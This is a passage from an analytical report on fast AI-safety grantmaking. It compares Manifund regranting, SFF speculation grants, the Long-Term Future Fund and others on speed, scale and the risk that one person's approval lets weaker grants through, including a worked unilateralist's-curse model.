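| 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.1M | $2.0M |
| 2026 | 34 suggested | $50,000 | $2M to $5M sought | unclear |

The 2025 figures cover April 2025 to June 2026, and the 2024 figure is the July 2026 total minus the other two years. According to Manifund, 22 regrantors had given that total of $5.1 million to 201 projects. By late November 2026, Manifund put the regrantors' total at $5.64 million, a little under a third of the $18 million that had gone to all the projects it had helped to fund.

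For 2025, Manifund looked for regrantors with good taste in projects, at least five hours a month to spare and contacts that other funders lacked. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers, reasoning that they could already get money to projects they liked, so giving them a budget would make less difference. The first ten regrantors it announced included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Manifund told regrantors to favour small, urgent grants to people they knew, and to leave organisations that had already raised $1 million to larger funders.

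They partly followed this advice. Of the 146 grants that Manifund lists for the 2025 cycle, 72 were for $5,000 or less, such as $600 to present a poster at a conference in Tokyo. But ten grants of $50,000 or more made up over 40% of the money. Five regrantors together gave $365,000 to Forethought, which does research on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, and four gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which SFF and the Future Fund had also supported. Three of the first ten regrantors announced don't appear on the list, so some regrantors were still inactive, though this was less common than at the Future Fund.

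In 2026 Manifund sought at least $2 million for regranting and hoped for $5 million. It planned to give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each if it raised the smaller sum. If it raised the larger, it would give 15 experienced regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, leaving $1 million for people who choose well. A later post suggested dividing $2 million among more people, with $50,000 each for 34 regrantors, not all of whom had agreed to take part. The list includes Habryka, Linchuan Zhang and several founders whose projects Manifund's regrantors had funded early on. Manifund also became more interested in professional grantmakers, because they come across projects too small or too unusual for their employers to fund.

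### Regrantors who use their own money

Many of Manifund's regrantors work at AI companies. In 2023 they knew a lot about the field but couldn't easily sell their company shares. By 2026 selling was becoming easier, and Manifund decided to ask them to fund part of their own budgets. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give can also join as a fully self-funded regrantor. Manifund handles the paperwork and asks donors to add 5% for its running costs.

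A self-funded regrantor is effectively a donor using Manifund's payment system. In ordinary regranting, a donor can cut a regrantor's budget if they dislike the regrantor's choices, or increase it if the regrantor has a good record. No one has that power over self-funded regrantors, but because they are spending their own money, they have less reason than D's regrantors to empty a budget in December.

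Regrantors can also invest or lend money instead of giving it. JueYan Zhang of AISTOF put $400,000 into the company Equistamp and $350,000 into Seldon this way, according to Manifund. If an investment pays off or a borrower repays a loan, the money generally goes back into the regrantor's account for new grants.

Manifund tried the idea with the AI researcher Leo Gao. Gao messaged Chen to ask for help with the logistics of very small grants, sent him a plan and launched the programme the same day. Gao wanted "unusual ambitious ideas" that other funders might hesitate over, not standard academic proposals. Manifund's *Find funding fast* reports that he had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mainly for technical AI safety, and was looking for more.

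Money from AI company employees depends on the value of a few companies, a risk the Future Fund's grantees know well. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had much of their wealth tied to AI, in which case a crash would hit SFF, Coefficient Giving and the self-funded regrantors at the same time.

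## Three views of what these funds achieved

Employees of AI companies may soon give away billions of dollars, and people who have run the fast funds disagree about whether those funds are a good model for spending that money. Supporters think that by letting more people approve grants, the funds supported good projects that foundations would have missed or reached late. Critics think that doing so mostly got weaker projects funded. Caleb Parikh, who closed the Long-Term Future Fund, thinks the field is most short of people who notice important things that others overlook.

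### The case for letting more people approve grants

In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund argued that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." A researcher may know two or three people who could do excellent work with a little money, while a professional who has already funded the best projects they know of must choose among less promising ones. The researcher can then make better grants without having better judgment, as long as they know of a few good projects that the professional hasn't heard of.

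Manifund thinks such knowledge is common, because every grantmaker's contacts, location and expertise limit what they can see. Joel Becker's regrants fit this view well. In *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that three of the people he funded, including Rob Long, had asked for money only because of him. Two others, the activist Holly Elmore and Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, were hard to support with charitable money. Open Philanthropy had more or less declined to fund another two projects. Becker also chose not to fund some projects he liked, because he thought other funders could judge them with less effort.

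These examples are good but not conclusive. Someone who hadn't asked for money in October might still have asked in January, and a project that Open Philanthropy passed on is the kind that critics worry about. The argument also requires regrantors to know about different things, because ten regrantors who would all fund the same organisation first identify only one first choice. Five of Manifund's regrantors gave to Forethought in the 2025 cycle, so their knowledge overlapped at least partly.

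Manifund also claims that regranting is easier to expand. A foundation that wants to double its grantmaking has to recruit, train, manage and trust new staff, whereas Manifund can give many people small budgets and then give more to those who choose well. Increasing budgets this way only works if somebody finds out which grants were good. Regranting can also train people. Becker, for example, started regranting in 2023 and two years later joined METR, which measures what AI models can do.

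Some supporters think the main fault of regranting was that there was too little of it. ChinaTalk had two part-time staff and a $35,000 annual budget before Manifund's regrantors gave it $38,000. It later found other funding and began expanding to five full-time employees. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* says a larger regranting programme could have made this happen sooner.

Zvi Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka add an argument about large institutions. Mowshowitz expects new donors to choose safe grants that are easy to justify, or to give their money to regranting organisations, by which he means institutions with staff, not individuals with their own budgets. He thinks such institutions become bureaucratic and conservative, worry too much about funding what others have rejected, and "make correlated mistakes". If they all rely on the same few experts, none will fund a project those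 experts wrongly dismiss.

Habryka blames much of this caution on the difficulty of trusting advisers. He told Chen that donors can't easily tell good advice from bad, which tempts advisers to recommend grants that sound good to someone who thinks about them only briefly. He thinks Longview Philanthropy has to pick grants that look credible, and that this often rules out 99% of the impact. That figure is a guess, and Habryka was planning a rival platform when he gave it. Manifund was also raising money, and Mowshowitz was about to become an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

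Habryka thinks SFF has also become too cautious, although it lets many people approve grants. He said its managers had blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations in the 2026 round, after about 25 such organisations had reason to expect money. He estimated that the delayed grants totalled $3 million to $10 million. SFF has since said that speculators approved over $8 million that April and May, so the programme as a whole continued. Still, having forty people who can approve grants does little to help an applicant if the fund's managers can overrule all of them.

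### The case that weaker projects got through

Several of the critics made these grants themselves. One is Rebecca Kagan, the former manager who thought a shortage of time had affected whom the Long-Term Future Fund chose. In the same comment on Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she wrote that managers had little support but "a fair amount of power". She didn't return to the fund after a break, partly because she had grown sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision". She also said that managers short of time were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an applicant. If she is right, the fund was less independent of Open Philanthropy than it looked.

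In its early reports, the fund was frank about the basis for some decisions. In one round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad medallists copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction about scientific reasoning. Habryka, who wrote up the grant, didn't know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of the team, but he knew they were working with experienced partners and thought little could go wrong. In the same round, Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for research by a person with whom he had founded a company, a connection he disclosed. He had also worked with the applicant for years. Supporters value this kind of first-hand knowledge in a regrantor, while critics think it can lead to favouritism.

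In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman, an SFF recommender that year, complained that recommenders had too little time. SFF asked them to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each, and score their interest in each one. Stein-Perlman thought he had read none in full, and said that recommenders often used AI summaries instead. Some also misunderstood the curves they were drawing. One experienced recommender drew curves implying that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed them after Stein-Perlman objected. A recommender who suspected the example was about them replied that the curves made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

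SFF answered that recommenders only had to skim most of the applications and form opinions on 50, and that they did divide up the closer work. Mowshowitz, who served in the same round, thought Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms were valid but still had a positive view of the process. Stein-Perlman also had a positive view of it, with reservations. He guessed that SFF's grants probably did more than half as much good as a better system could do with the same budget.

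Critics also worry about which projects these funds attract. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch, 2023) describes the problem. If a fairly well-known project still needs money, other funders have quite possibly rejected it, sometimes for reasons they can't make public. A new funder sees a promising application without knowing about those rejections.

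Zhang gave disguised examples of projects, many of which other funders or private donors later paid for. One academic claimed that a line of research was new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was common. Another applicant had produced nothing with an earlier grant and given no explanation. Some cases were more serious, such as those with credible evidence that the applicant had faked data. Several donors told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would fund it and they could do so faster. In several of those cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

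The examples show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Zhang chose them partly because they involved possible harm, and he wrote that funders reject most projects because the likely results don't justify the cost. He also included a case where caution would have been a mistake. While he was looking into worrying signs about an applicant, another funder funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks, and as far as he could tell none of his worries came true. Zhang was broadly glad to see more funders, because independent ones are less likely to overlook the same unusual project.

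Funders could avoid some of these mistakes by asking each other about applicants. Chen replied to Zhang that this was worth doing for grants above about $50,000, but that for smaller ones it took up grantmakers' time and made the applicant wait. Manifund had checked with the Long-Term Future Fund or Lightspeed on two of its first 20 or so grants. An anonymous commenter objected to private enquiries, arguing that if one funder's doubts about an applicant are too weak to publish, other funders should usually make up their own minds. Sharing such doubts could produce the correlated mistakes that Mowshowitz complains about.

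The risk of funding harmful projects is greatest when one person's approval is enough. Stefan Schubert, commenting on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022), warned that spreading out decisions could get more of these projects funded. He cited the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several people who can each act alone effectively decides for everyone, even when the others are right to hold back. Schubert thought the risk probably depended on the cause and the type of project.

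Parikh's experience suggests that this matters for AI safety grants. He wrote in 2023 that quite a few grants seemed borderline to some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers but "pretty negative" to others, particularly the more experienced managers. As a compromise, Becker suggested that junior grantmakers learn to spot possible harm and be allowed to approve low-risk grants alone, while a senior colleague checked the rest.

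Critics also say that funds rarely check the results of their grants. Bergal stopped requiring the Long-Term Future Fund's managers to write detailed reports on their grants because they were overwhelmed with applications. She hoped some would keep writing them, but few did. At SFF, according to Stein-Perlman, nobody is responsible for following an organisation from one year to the next. Without checking results, a fund can't tell which of its people choose grants badly, so poor choices can continue for years.

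Some of these critics still thought well of the funds overall. Bergal thought the Long-Term Future Fund had a good overall effect, and Stein-Perlman thought the same of SFF. The stronger claim, that the funds mainly paid for weaker work, is true only if the problems these critics describe affected most of the money.

### Rare successes and possible harm

Supporters can accept much of this criticism and still defend the funds. Chen compared grantmaking to investing in startups, where one huge success can pay for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant can also cause harm, for example by funding someone who is careless with dangerous information. Chen agreed that this mattered and used two hypothetical sets of 100 projects to show when it would matter most.

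| | Mostly safe set | Dangerous set |
|---|---|---|
| Great successes | 1, worth +1,000 | 2, worth +1,000 each |
| Harmful projects | 4, worth −100 each | 3, worth −1,000 each |
| Projects with almost no effect | 95 | 95 |
| Total if a funder pays for everything | +600 | −1,000 |

Suppose a careful check would catch every harmful project but might also reject a great success. In the mostly safe set, the check is better than funding everything only if it has less than a 40% chance of rejecting the one success. In the dangerous set, it is better than funding everything even if it rejects both successes.

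Chen thinks real projects are more like the mostly safe set, and that the best ones often don't look impressive at the start. His own company, Manifold, looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for its first grant, and the startup programme Y Combinator had turned it down. Habryka agrees with much of Chen's approach but is more worried about harm. He told Chen that anyone trying to influence the course of AI should expect a substantial chance of making things worse.

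Stein-Perlman's arithmetic in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* supports Chen's view. Suppose a grantmaker finds a project ten times as good as the funding bar and gets it $1 million that would otherwise have gone to a project exactly at the bar. The gain is worth $9 million spent at the bar. Stopping a $1 million grant to a project half as good as the bar gains only $500,000, so one exceptional find would make up for failing to stop 18 such grants. However, the calculation leaves out projects that do harm, which are what Kaufman and Habryka are worried about.

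### Parikh's case that evaluation time isn't the main limit

Parikh wrote in EA Funds' announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund's closure that he doesn't think "evaluator hours" are the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He would rather the field got better at noticing "underrated and important considerations" and acting on them decisively. If nobody has noticed that a kind of project matters, nobody will apply to do it, so hiring more people to read applications won't get it funded.

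Parikh thinks full-time grantmaking does little to develop this ability. Grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. Without years of earlier experience, they rarely understand an area well enough to back a promising idea that others ignore or look down on. They also find it hard to change course quickly, because they have made commitments to people in the field and have to seek out information that someone running a project can't avoid.

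This was part of the reason the Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time managers. Habryka agrees with this approach and told Chen that professional grantmaking is "deeply harmed by the fact that you don't get to experience things". He thinks Coefficient Giving did better when more of its grantmakers also published their own ideas. Chen said this was why he still liked regranting, since regrantors spend most of their time on other work.

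Parikh, Habryka and Chen thus largely agree about who should choose grants. But Parikh's argument implies that adding more regrantors won't help much if they all have the same ideas about what matters. Kagan disagrees with Parikh more directly, because she wanted the fund to hire managers with more time and less expertise. Bergal found that some evaluators she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject an excellent project or missed a serious drawback. She couldn't tell when this had happened without reading the whole application herself, so they saved her little time.

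Parikh's view is hard to test because nobody can count the important ideas that everyone has missed. The history of his own fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, gives it only limited support. The fund had the kind of managers he recommends, yet by the end it seemed to lack the staff time to assess and process grants. Parikh says dedicated staff help greatly with small grants. It could well be that a lack of staff time delays a $30,000 grant to someone who has already applied, while donors deciding how to spend the next billion dollars are limited by a shortage of ideas.

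### The questions that divide them

Parikh could be right whether or not the fast funds did well, since a fund can pay good applicants quickly while everyone overlooks something more important. Supporters and critics disagree about what the funds' own grants achieved, and four questions divide them:

- Did the money really arrive sooner? Supporters need the whole process to have been faster, from first contact to payment, and by enough to change what people did.
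- Does one-person approval select worse projects? Critics need to show that the extra projects it lets through are mostly below the bar or harmful. Supporters need some of them to be excellent projects that a committee would have refused.
- How did the projects turn out? Manifund thinks a few successes can prove the value of its programme, and its main example is Timaeus, a research group that its regrantors funded early. That argument depends on how large the successes were, and on how much harm the other grants did.
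- Would others have paid? Stein-Perlman thinks SFF's recommenders pay too little attention to whether Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, would have funded the same organisation anyway.

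## How quickly money moved, how much of it, and what held it back

None of these funders seems to have published how long applicants waited between first contacting it and being able to spend the grant, which one would need to know to tell whether the money arrived sooner. Most give only an aim or a typical case, and the two that have published measurements timed different steps. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports how long the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) took to answer applicants, while Coefficient Giving measured how long it took to pay grants after formal approval.

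Coefficient Giving's open calls are a fairer comparison than its ordinary grants because applicants start the process there too. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, Coefficient Giving promised to answer a 300-word note within two weeks and to try to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team aimed to decide most applications within eight weeks. In another call, which had closed by February 2026, Coefficient Giving aimed to respond in six to eight weeks.

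| Funder and step | Promise or typical time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, staff check of a regrant | Usually 72 hours | None published |
| Manifund, regrantor's recommendation to money in the bank | Under a week at best | None published |
| Speculation grant, request to approval | One week at the earliest | None published |
| Speculation grant, approval to payment | Within a month for most | None published |
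| Survival and Flourishing Fund, full round | Six to eight months | None published |
| Lightcone Commons, deadline to recommendation | About two months | None published |
| Lightcone Commons, recommendation to payment | Up to two months | None published |
| Long-Term Future Fund, application to answer | Three weeks for most, two months for all | Median 29 days (January 2022 to April 2023); mean 54 days (all years to 2023) |
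| Coefficient, investigation | One to three months, or four to six if complex | None published |
| Coefficient, full proposal to decision in an open call | Six weeks to two months | None published |
| Coefficient, formal approval to payment | A few weeks for simple grants | Median in 2024: 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, 40 for nonprofits elsewhere, 50 for American universities, 76 for universities elsewhere |

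The fastest grants are all ones that one person can approve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a lucky applicant could receive a speculation grant in about five weeks. But the fund's full round, which allocates most of its money, takes longer than an ordinary Coefficient investigation.

Lightcone Commons may not be much faster for people who apply to its rounds. Under the timetable in *Lightcone Commons*, someone who applied on 22 August 2026 would wait two months for a recommendation, while someone who applied on 24 August would wait five months, until the January round. If applications arrive steadily, the average wait is three and a half months, and payment can take another two months. Coefficient takes roughly two to four months to pay an ordinary American nonprofit. The comparison is biased in Coefficient's favor, because those months are counted from when an investigator takes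 an interest, and many small projects never reach that point.

The LTFF is the only fund whose target response time outsiders can compare with its actual one. It aimed to answer most applicants within three weeks, but half of them waited more than 29 days. The mean wait was 54 days, which suggests that a few applicants waited far longer, although the median and mean cover different periods. Both figures also seem to include rejections, which take less work than approvals.

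Applicants complained in public about these delays. One described waiting four months for the LTFF, with emails unanswered, and knew a couple of people with similar problems. A psychotherapist applied on 20 October to a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, for money to treat people who couldn't afford therapy. The therapist gave 24 November as a hard deadline, received an automatic reply to expect a decision by then, and stopped taking new clients in the meantime. The date passed without an answer, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, apologised on 5 December.

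Uncertainty seems to have bothered some applicants more than the wait. One suggested that funders promise a date they could meet very easily, so that applicants could plan around it. Bergal took much of the blame for the LTFF's unreliability. She changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadlines and to encourage them to apply elsewhere too.

### How much of the field's money these funds moved

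The fast funds gave about 9% of the AI safety philanthropy that can be counted for 2025. The sum below uses the 2025 figures given earlier, but counts only the AI part of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It also includes three larger funders, Longview Philanthropy, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, based on Manifund's rough numbers from summer 2026.

| AI safety giving in 2025 | Amount |
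|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI grants only | $29M |
| AISTOF, by Manifund's estimate | $15M |
| Manifund | $6M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M |
| Less AISTOF's money sent through Manifund | −$1.75M |
| **Fast funds together** | **about $49M** |
| Coefficient Giving, public grants | $409M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M |
| Macroscopic | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M |
| **All of these funders** | **about $558M** |

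The true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 10%. Manifund had earlier put AISTOF at $10 million, and up to $9.7 million of SFF's total was in matching pledges that may not all have paid out. Using that AISTOF figure, excluding the pledges, and counting Coefficient at $500 million to allow for grants missing from its public lists lowers the share to 5.5%. Longview mostly advises other donors, so all of its money may also appear in other rows, in which case the share rises to 10%. The figures leave out private donors and AI companies' own spending on safety, and including them would lower the share.

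Even less of the money moved quickly. SFF's speculators paid out about $6.7 million in 2025. Counting only that amount instead of SFF's whole total, the fast money comes to $27 million, or about 5%. More than half of it is from AISTOF, and outsiders can't check how quickly AISTOF moves.

A small amount of fast money could still matter if it determines which organisations exist a few years later. EA Funds makes this argument for its new Transformative AI Fund, saying that large grants go to established organisations, most of which began with a small grant. It also says that applicants who can't get money in time may take a safer option, such as a PhD or a secure job.

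Because of that second point, a fund's average time saved is a poor measure of the value of its speed. Suppose two researchers each ask for $30,000, and a fund answers in two weeks instead of ten. The first has a job they can keep while they wait, so the quick answer brings the project forward by eight weeks. The second has a job offer that expires in three weeks, so whether the project happens at all depends on the quick answer. A fund can therefore get much of the benefit of speed by answering applicants like the second quickly and letting those like the first wait. Bergal was pushing the LTFF towards a slightly different approach, prioritising applications that looked especially promising at a quick glance.

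### Fast Grants as an outside test

None of the AI safety funds seems to have published a survey asking grantees what an earlier start was worth to them. Fast Grants, a COVID-19 research programme, published such a survey. The economist Tyler Cowen and the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison helped start the programme in April 2020, and its founders described the results in the online magazine Future (2021).

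The form took less than 30 minutes to fill in, and the founders aimed to decide within 48 hours and pay a few days later. They accepted only scientists who ran their own labs or research programmes and were already working on COVID-19. They expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 serious ones within a week and more than 6,000 over the whole programme.

Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours each. At least three reviewers read each successful application, but enthusiasm from one or two was enough. The first grants went out within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, says its decisions typically take 200 to 600 days.

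Fortune (2023) reports that Fast Grants made grants of $10,000 to $500,000 and had distributed all its money, over $50 million, to more than 260 projects by January 2022. It accepted about 4% of applications, the same rate as the Future Fund's open call. The reviewers' combined time works out to between four and eight minutes per application.

In the founders' survey of grantees, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. The 64% is probably too high, since grantees had reason to be grateful and the founders thought it quite possible that most would have found funding eventually. The founders' best guess was that the programme had brought some quite important work forward by perhaps six months. This is at the low end of the range in the Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, an earlier appeal to donors, which had promised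 to speed up work by as much as six to nine months.

The survey is still good evidence that capable people can go without money while institutions take a long time to decide. A team at Yale couldn't get timely funding from its own School of Public Health for a saliva test that turned out to work as well as a nasal swab. Many of the grantees worked at leading universities and had little or no other funding for their COVID-19 research when they applied.

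The quality of these fast decisions is harder to judge. The founders doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many of their choices, but they didn't test this. InfluenceWatch, citing a *Washington Post* report from October 2020, says several scientists doubted such hasty review would produce well-designed studies. The founders also said 48 hours isn't always the best turnaround.

An AI safety fund would find it harder to decide so quickly. Every Fast Grants applicant already ran a lab or research programme, so someone else had checked their competence, and most had a university that could receive the money. A fund that pays a recent graduate working alone has to check their competence and arrange the payment itself. A delay of a few months also did more harm in 2020, when thousands of people were dying of COVID-19 every day, than it does in most research.

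Getting money out quickly also didn't always speed up the work. The founders paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other internal bodies were slow to approve them. The founders concluded that the programme hadn't changed the timeline for vaccines, which mattered most.

### The strain on the 2026 round

SFF's recommenders had far more time per application than the Fast Grants reviewers. Twelve recommenders working the expected 30 hours each would have 360 hours, or nearly two hours for each of about 200 applications. Yet Mowshowitz wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down". The critical post he attributes to "Zack" is Zach Stein-Perlman's *SFF is very suboptimal*.

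Much of the trouble was that every recommender had to deal with every application. Mowshowitz complained that the procedure split the work into many small tasks and sent recommenders back to the full list several times to little purpose. Fast Grants could divide its applications among reviewers because each reviewer only had to judge whether a project was very much worth funding. An SFF recommender has to estimate the value of the next dollar to each organisation relative to all the others, which is hard to do after seeing only a small part of the list.

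There were about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. The head of the organisation that runs SFF replied under Stein-Perlman's post that the only extra required work was skimming the additional 80. At the 20 seconds or so that SFF allowed for a first glance, that would take less than half an hour. But recommenders also had to form opinions on at least 50 applications. If they spent the entire 30 hours on those, they would have 36 minutes for each and no time for meetings.

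Some of the criticism of the software looks overstated in light of the reply. Stein-Perlman wrote that his changes were regularly deleted, but SFF's edit log showed one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. A bug that made it impossible to finish the first skim affected three proposals, and SFF fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The reply doesn't dispute that the job took much longer than 30 hours.

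They also disagreed about the application form. Stein-Perlman called it exceptionally long and thought it deterred promising projects, although a commenter used to NIH applications of over 100 pages found it much easier. SFF answered that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete with careful ones for attention. Fast Grants had a very short form and received almost no spam, but it was open only to people who ran their own research. Lightcone Commons asks four questions and is open to anyone, so its first few rounds should show whether SFF is right.

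The speculation grants of April and May relieved some of this pressure, since they came months before the round's results. Applicants without one waited five months from the deadline to the decision, by Stein-Perlman's count, which is long enough for an organisation's plans to change. He pointed out that some projects need at least a year's money in hand before they can start or expand, which a small early grant doesn't provide.

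### Part-time staff, legal checks and reliance on a few donors

Delays at the LTFF arose mainly because answering applicants was nobody's primary job. Bergal asked managers for at least five hours a week, but they gave less. She had no formal authority over them, so she couldn't count on regular hours or enforce deadlines. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, about 17 a week. If each took three hours of managers' time, the fund would have needed ten managers working five hours every week.

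Replacing fixed rounds with applications at any time slowed the fund down, although Bergal thought this change had done the most for its impact. Managers had been able to plan for a few busy weeks, but now they had to work steadily and track a separate deadline for each applicant. The collapse of FTX then brought more applications and harder decisions, and left at least one manager overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath.

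Hiring didn't solve this quickly. Bergal spent the most time on applications handled by the newest managers, so every departure added to her work. She was also reluctant to pull people from good research to read applications, which made her less persuasive as a recruiter. Parikh said trying out weaker candidates had made him less keen to hire more borderline candidates, but keener to create junior positions and add management.

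Legal checks slow some grants much more than others. Coefficient pays individuals as quickly as it pays American nonprofits, so grants to individuals can be fast if the funder has the right legal arrangements. The LTFF often found such grants difficult because its host charity had to take on the legal risk, as Parikh explained when EA Funds closed the fund. SFF avoids much of the problem by requiring individuals to find a fiscal sponsor before they apply. This makes SFF look faster than it is, because applicants have already spent time on a step that other funders handle later.

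Lightcone Commons can fund individuals, businesses and groups outside the United States because it has both a charity and a company for making payments. But Oliver Habryka warns that sending money to some countries, including Russia and India, is close to impossible.

A fund that relies on one or two donors is easy to start but hard for applicants to plan around. SFF's funders set the total only at the end of the round, so according to Stein-Perlman even recommenders have little idea how much an applicant will get. The LTFF ran short of money in 2023, after the whole field lost FTX's funding. Lightcone Commons is open to any large donor, but about $15 million of the $24 million tentatively committed to its first round came from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn is also SFF's main funder, and Moskovitz funds Coefficient, so if either changed his mind, it would affect more than one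 funder.

### Are evaluators, money or projects scarce?

More staff would help only if there were good projects waiting and money to pay for them. EA Funds thinks the field is most short of organisations. It says many fellowships and courses find and train people, but there is much less support for starting something new. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and thinks the field isn't ready for that much.

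Mowshowitz seems to disagree, since he would gladly have seen his choices in the 2026 round get "vastly more money" than it had, but SFF expected that round to be worth a few tens of millions of dollars. If only a tenth of Ransohoff's lower figure went to AI safety, it would be $3.7 billion a year, more than six times everything counted above for 2025. A $30 million round can easily leave good projects unfunded even if there are far too few of them for $3.7 billion.

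EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million and told donors that there were enough opportunities to spend several times more. Manifund has called fundraising the main limit on its regranting. So for small grants in 2026, the funders closest to the applicants mostly report too little money. The main contrary evidence is Peter Favaloro's experience at Open Philanthropy, which has far more to spend. A search there for missed technical safety projects found few excellent ones.

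Habryka and Luke Muehlhauser put more weight on recruiting evaluators. Habryka argues that foundations rarely attract the best people to judge grants, which is partly why Lightcone Commons pays evaluators a share of the money they direct. Muehlhauser says that without more grantmakers, Coefficient leaves money unspent for another year.

Each of these diagnoses suits whoever made it. Muehlhauser was recruiting grantmakers, Habryka was launching a platform for evaluators, EA Funds was raising money to start new organisations, and Mowshowitz was about to earn 2% of any money he directed through Lightcone Commons. The funds' actual spending is therefore better evidence than their statements.

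The LTFF was short of money in the summer of 2023, but by 2025 it seemed to lack people to assess and process grants. Manifund's regrantors spent slowly in 2023, then ran out of money in December. SFF's recommenders were short of time in 2026, and at least one also wanted far more money to give.

More money would thus have helped the LTFF in the summer of 2023, but it would have done little for applicants in 2025, who needed someone to read their proposals and get the grants through the host charity. If AI company employees do start giving billions, the shortage of people to do this work will worsen before any shortage of organisations does, because donors can move money much faster than a fund can hire and train a grantmaker.

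## Whether one person's approval lets weaker grants through

A donor who can't hire grantmakers fast enough can give budgets to more people and let each approve grants alone. Stefan Schubert has raised the unilateralist's curse as a worry about this. The idea comes from a philosophy paper with a simple mathematical model, which we can use to check when the worry applies.

### How the curse works

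*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want to do good and can each act without the others' consent. In one example, a wealthy landowner brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but one person's optimism was enough to cause a plague.

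In the model, a project has a true value, which is negative if the world would be better off without it. Each judge estimates that value with a random error and approves the project if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a judge approves only when the error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 0.16. If any one of *n* judges can approve the project alone, the chance that it goes ahead is

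1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The same assumptions give the chances for other rules and for a good project worth +1.

| Rule | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five can approve | 58% | over 99% |
| Any one of twenty can approve | 97% | over 99% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| Average of five estimates is above zero | 1% | 99% |
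| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

The bad project goes ahead because the most optimistic judge decides for everyone, even though none of these judges is careless or selfish and their estimates are right on average. Giving every judge a veto causes the opposite problem, and five judges with vetoes would stop more than half of the good projects.

Judges can correct for the curse without talking to each other if each sets a stricter cut-off, bearing in mind that their approval matters only if everyone else says no. If the true values of projects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best cut-off is 0.54 for two judges and 1 for four. With four judges, raising the cut-off from 0 to 1 reduces the bad project's chance of being funded from 50% to 9%, while the good project's chance only falls to 94%. To choose a cut-off, a regrantor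 needs to know roughly how many other people could fund the same project.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule of acting only if most of the people who could act would probably agree. A regrantor who followed it would fund only what a committee would have funded, but sooner. They concede that it isn't clear such conformity would have done good in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most people with access to them presumably thought that was a bad idea. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their paper.

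Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They add that the curse may have been useful only because other pressures made people too reluctant to act alone. Something similar could be true of AI safety funding if Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz are right that large foundations are too timid, since some excess optimism among regrantors would then bring the field closer to the right balance. This is a good defence of funding odd projects but a weak one of funding dangerous projects, because a foundation's timidity doesn't undo any damage those projects cause.

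### Where the model fits

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people consider the same project. When Joel Becker offered Rob Long $7,200, Long hadn't applied anywhere, so the chance of a mistake is closer to the 16% for one judge than to the 58% for five. It may well be lower, because the model assumes all judges are equally well informed. If someone who knows the applicant makes errors half as large, the chance of approving the bad project falls to about 2%.

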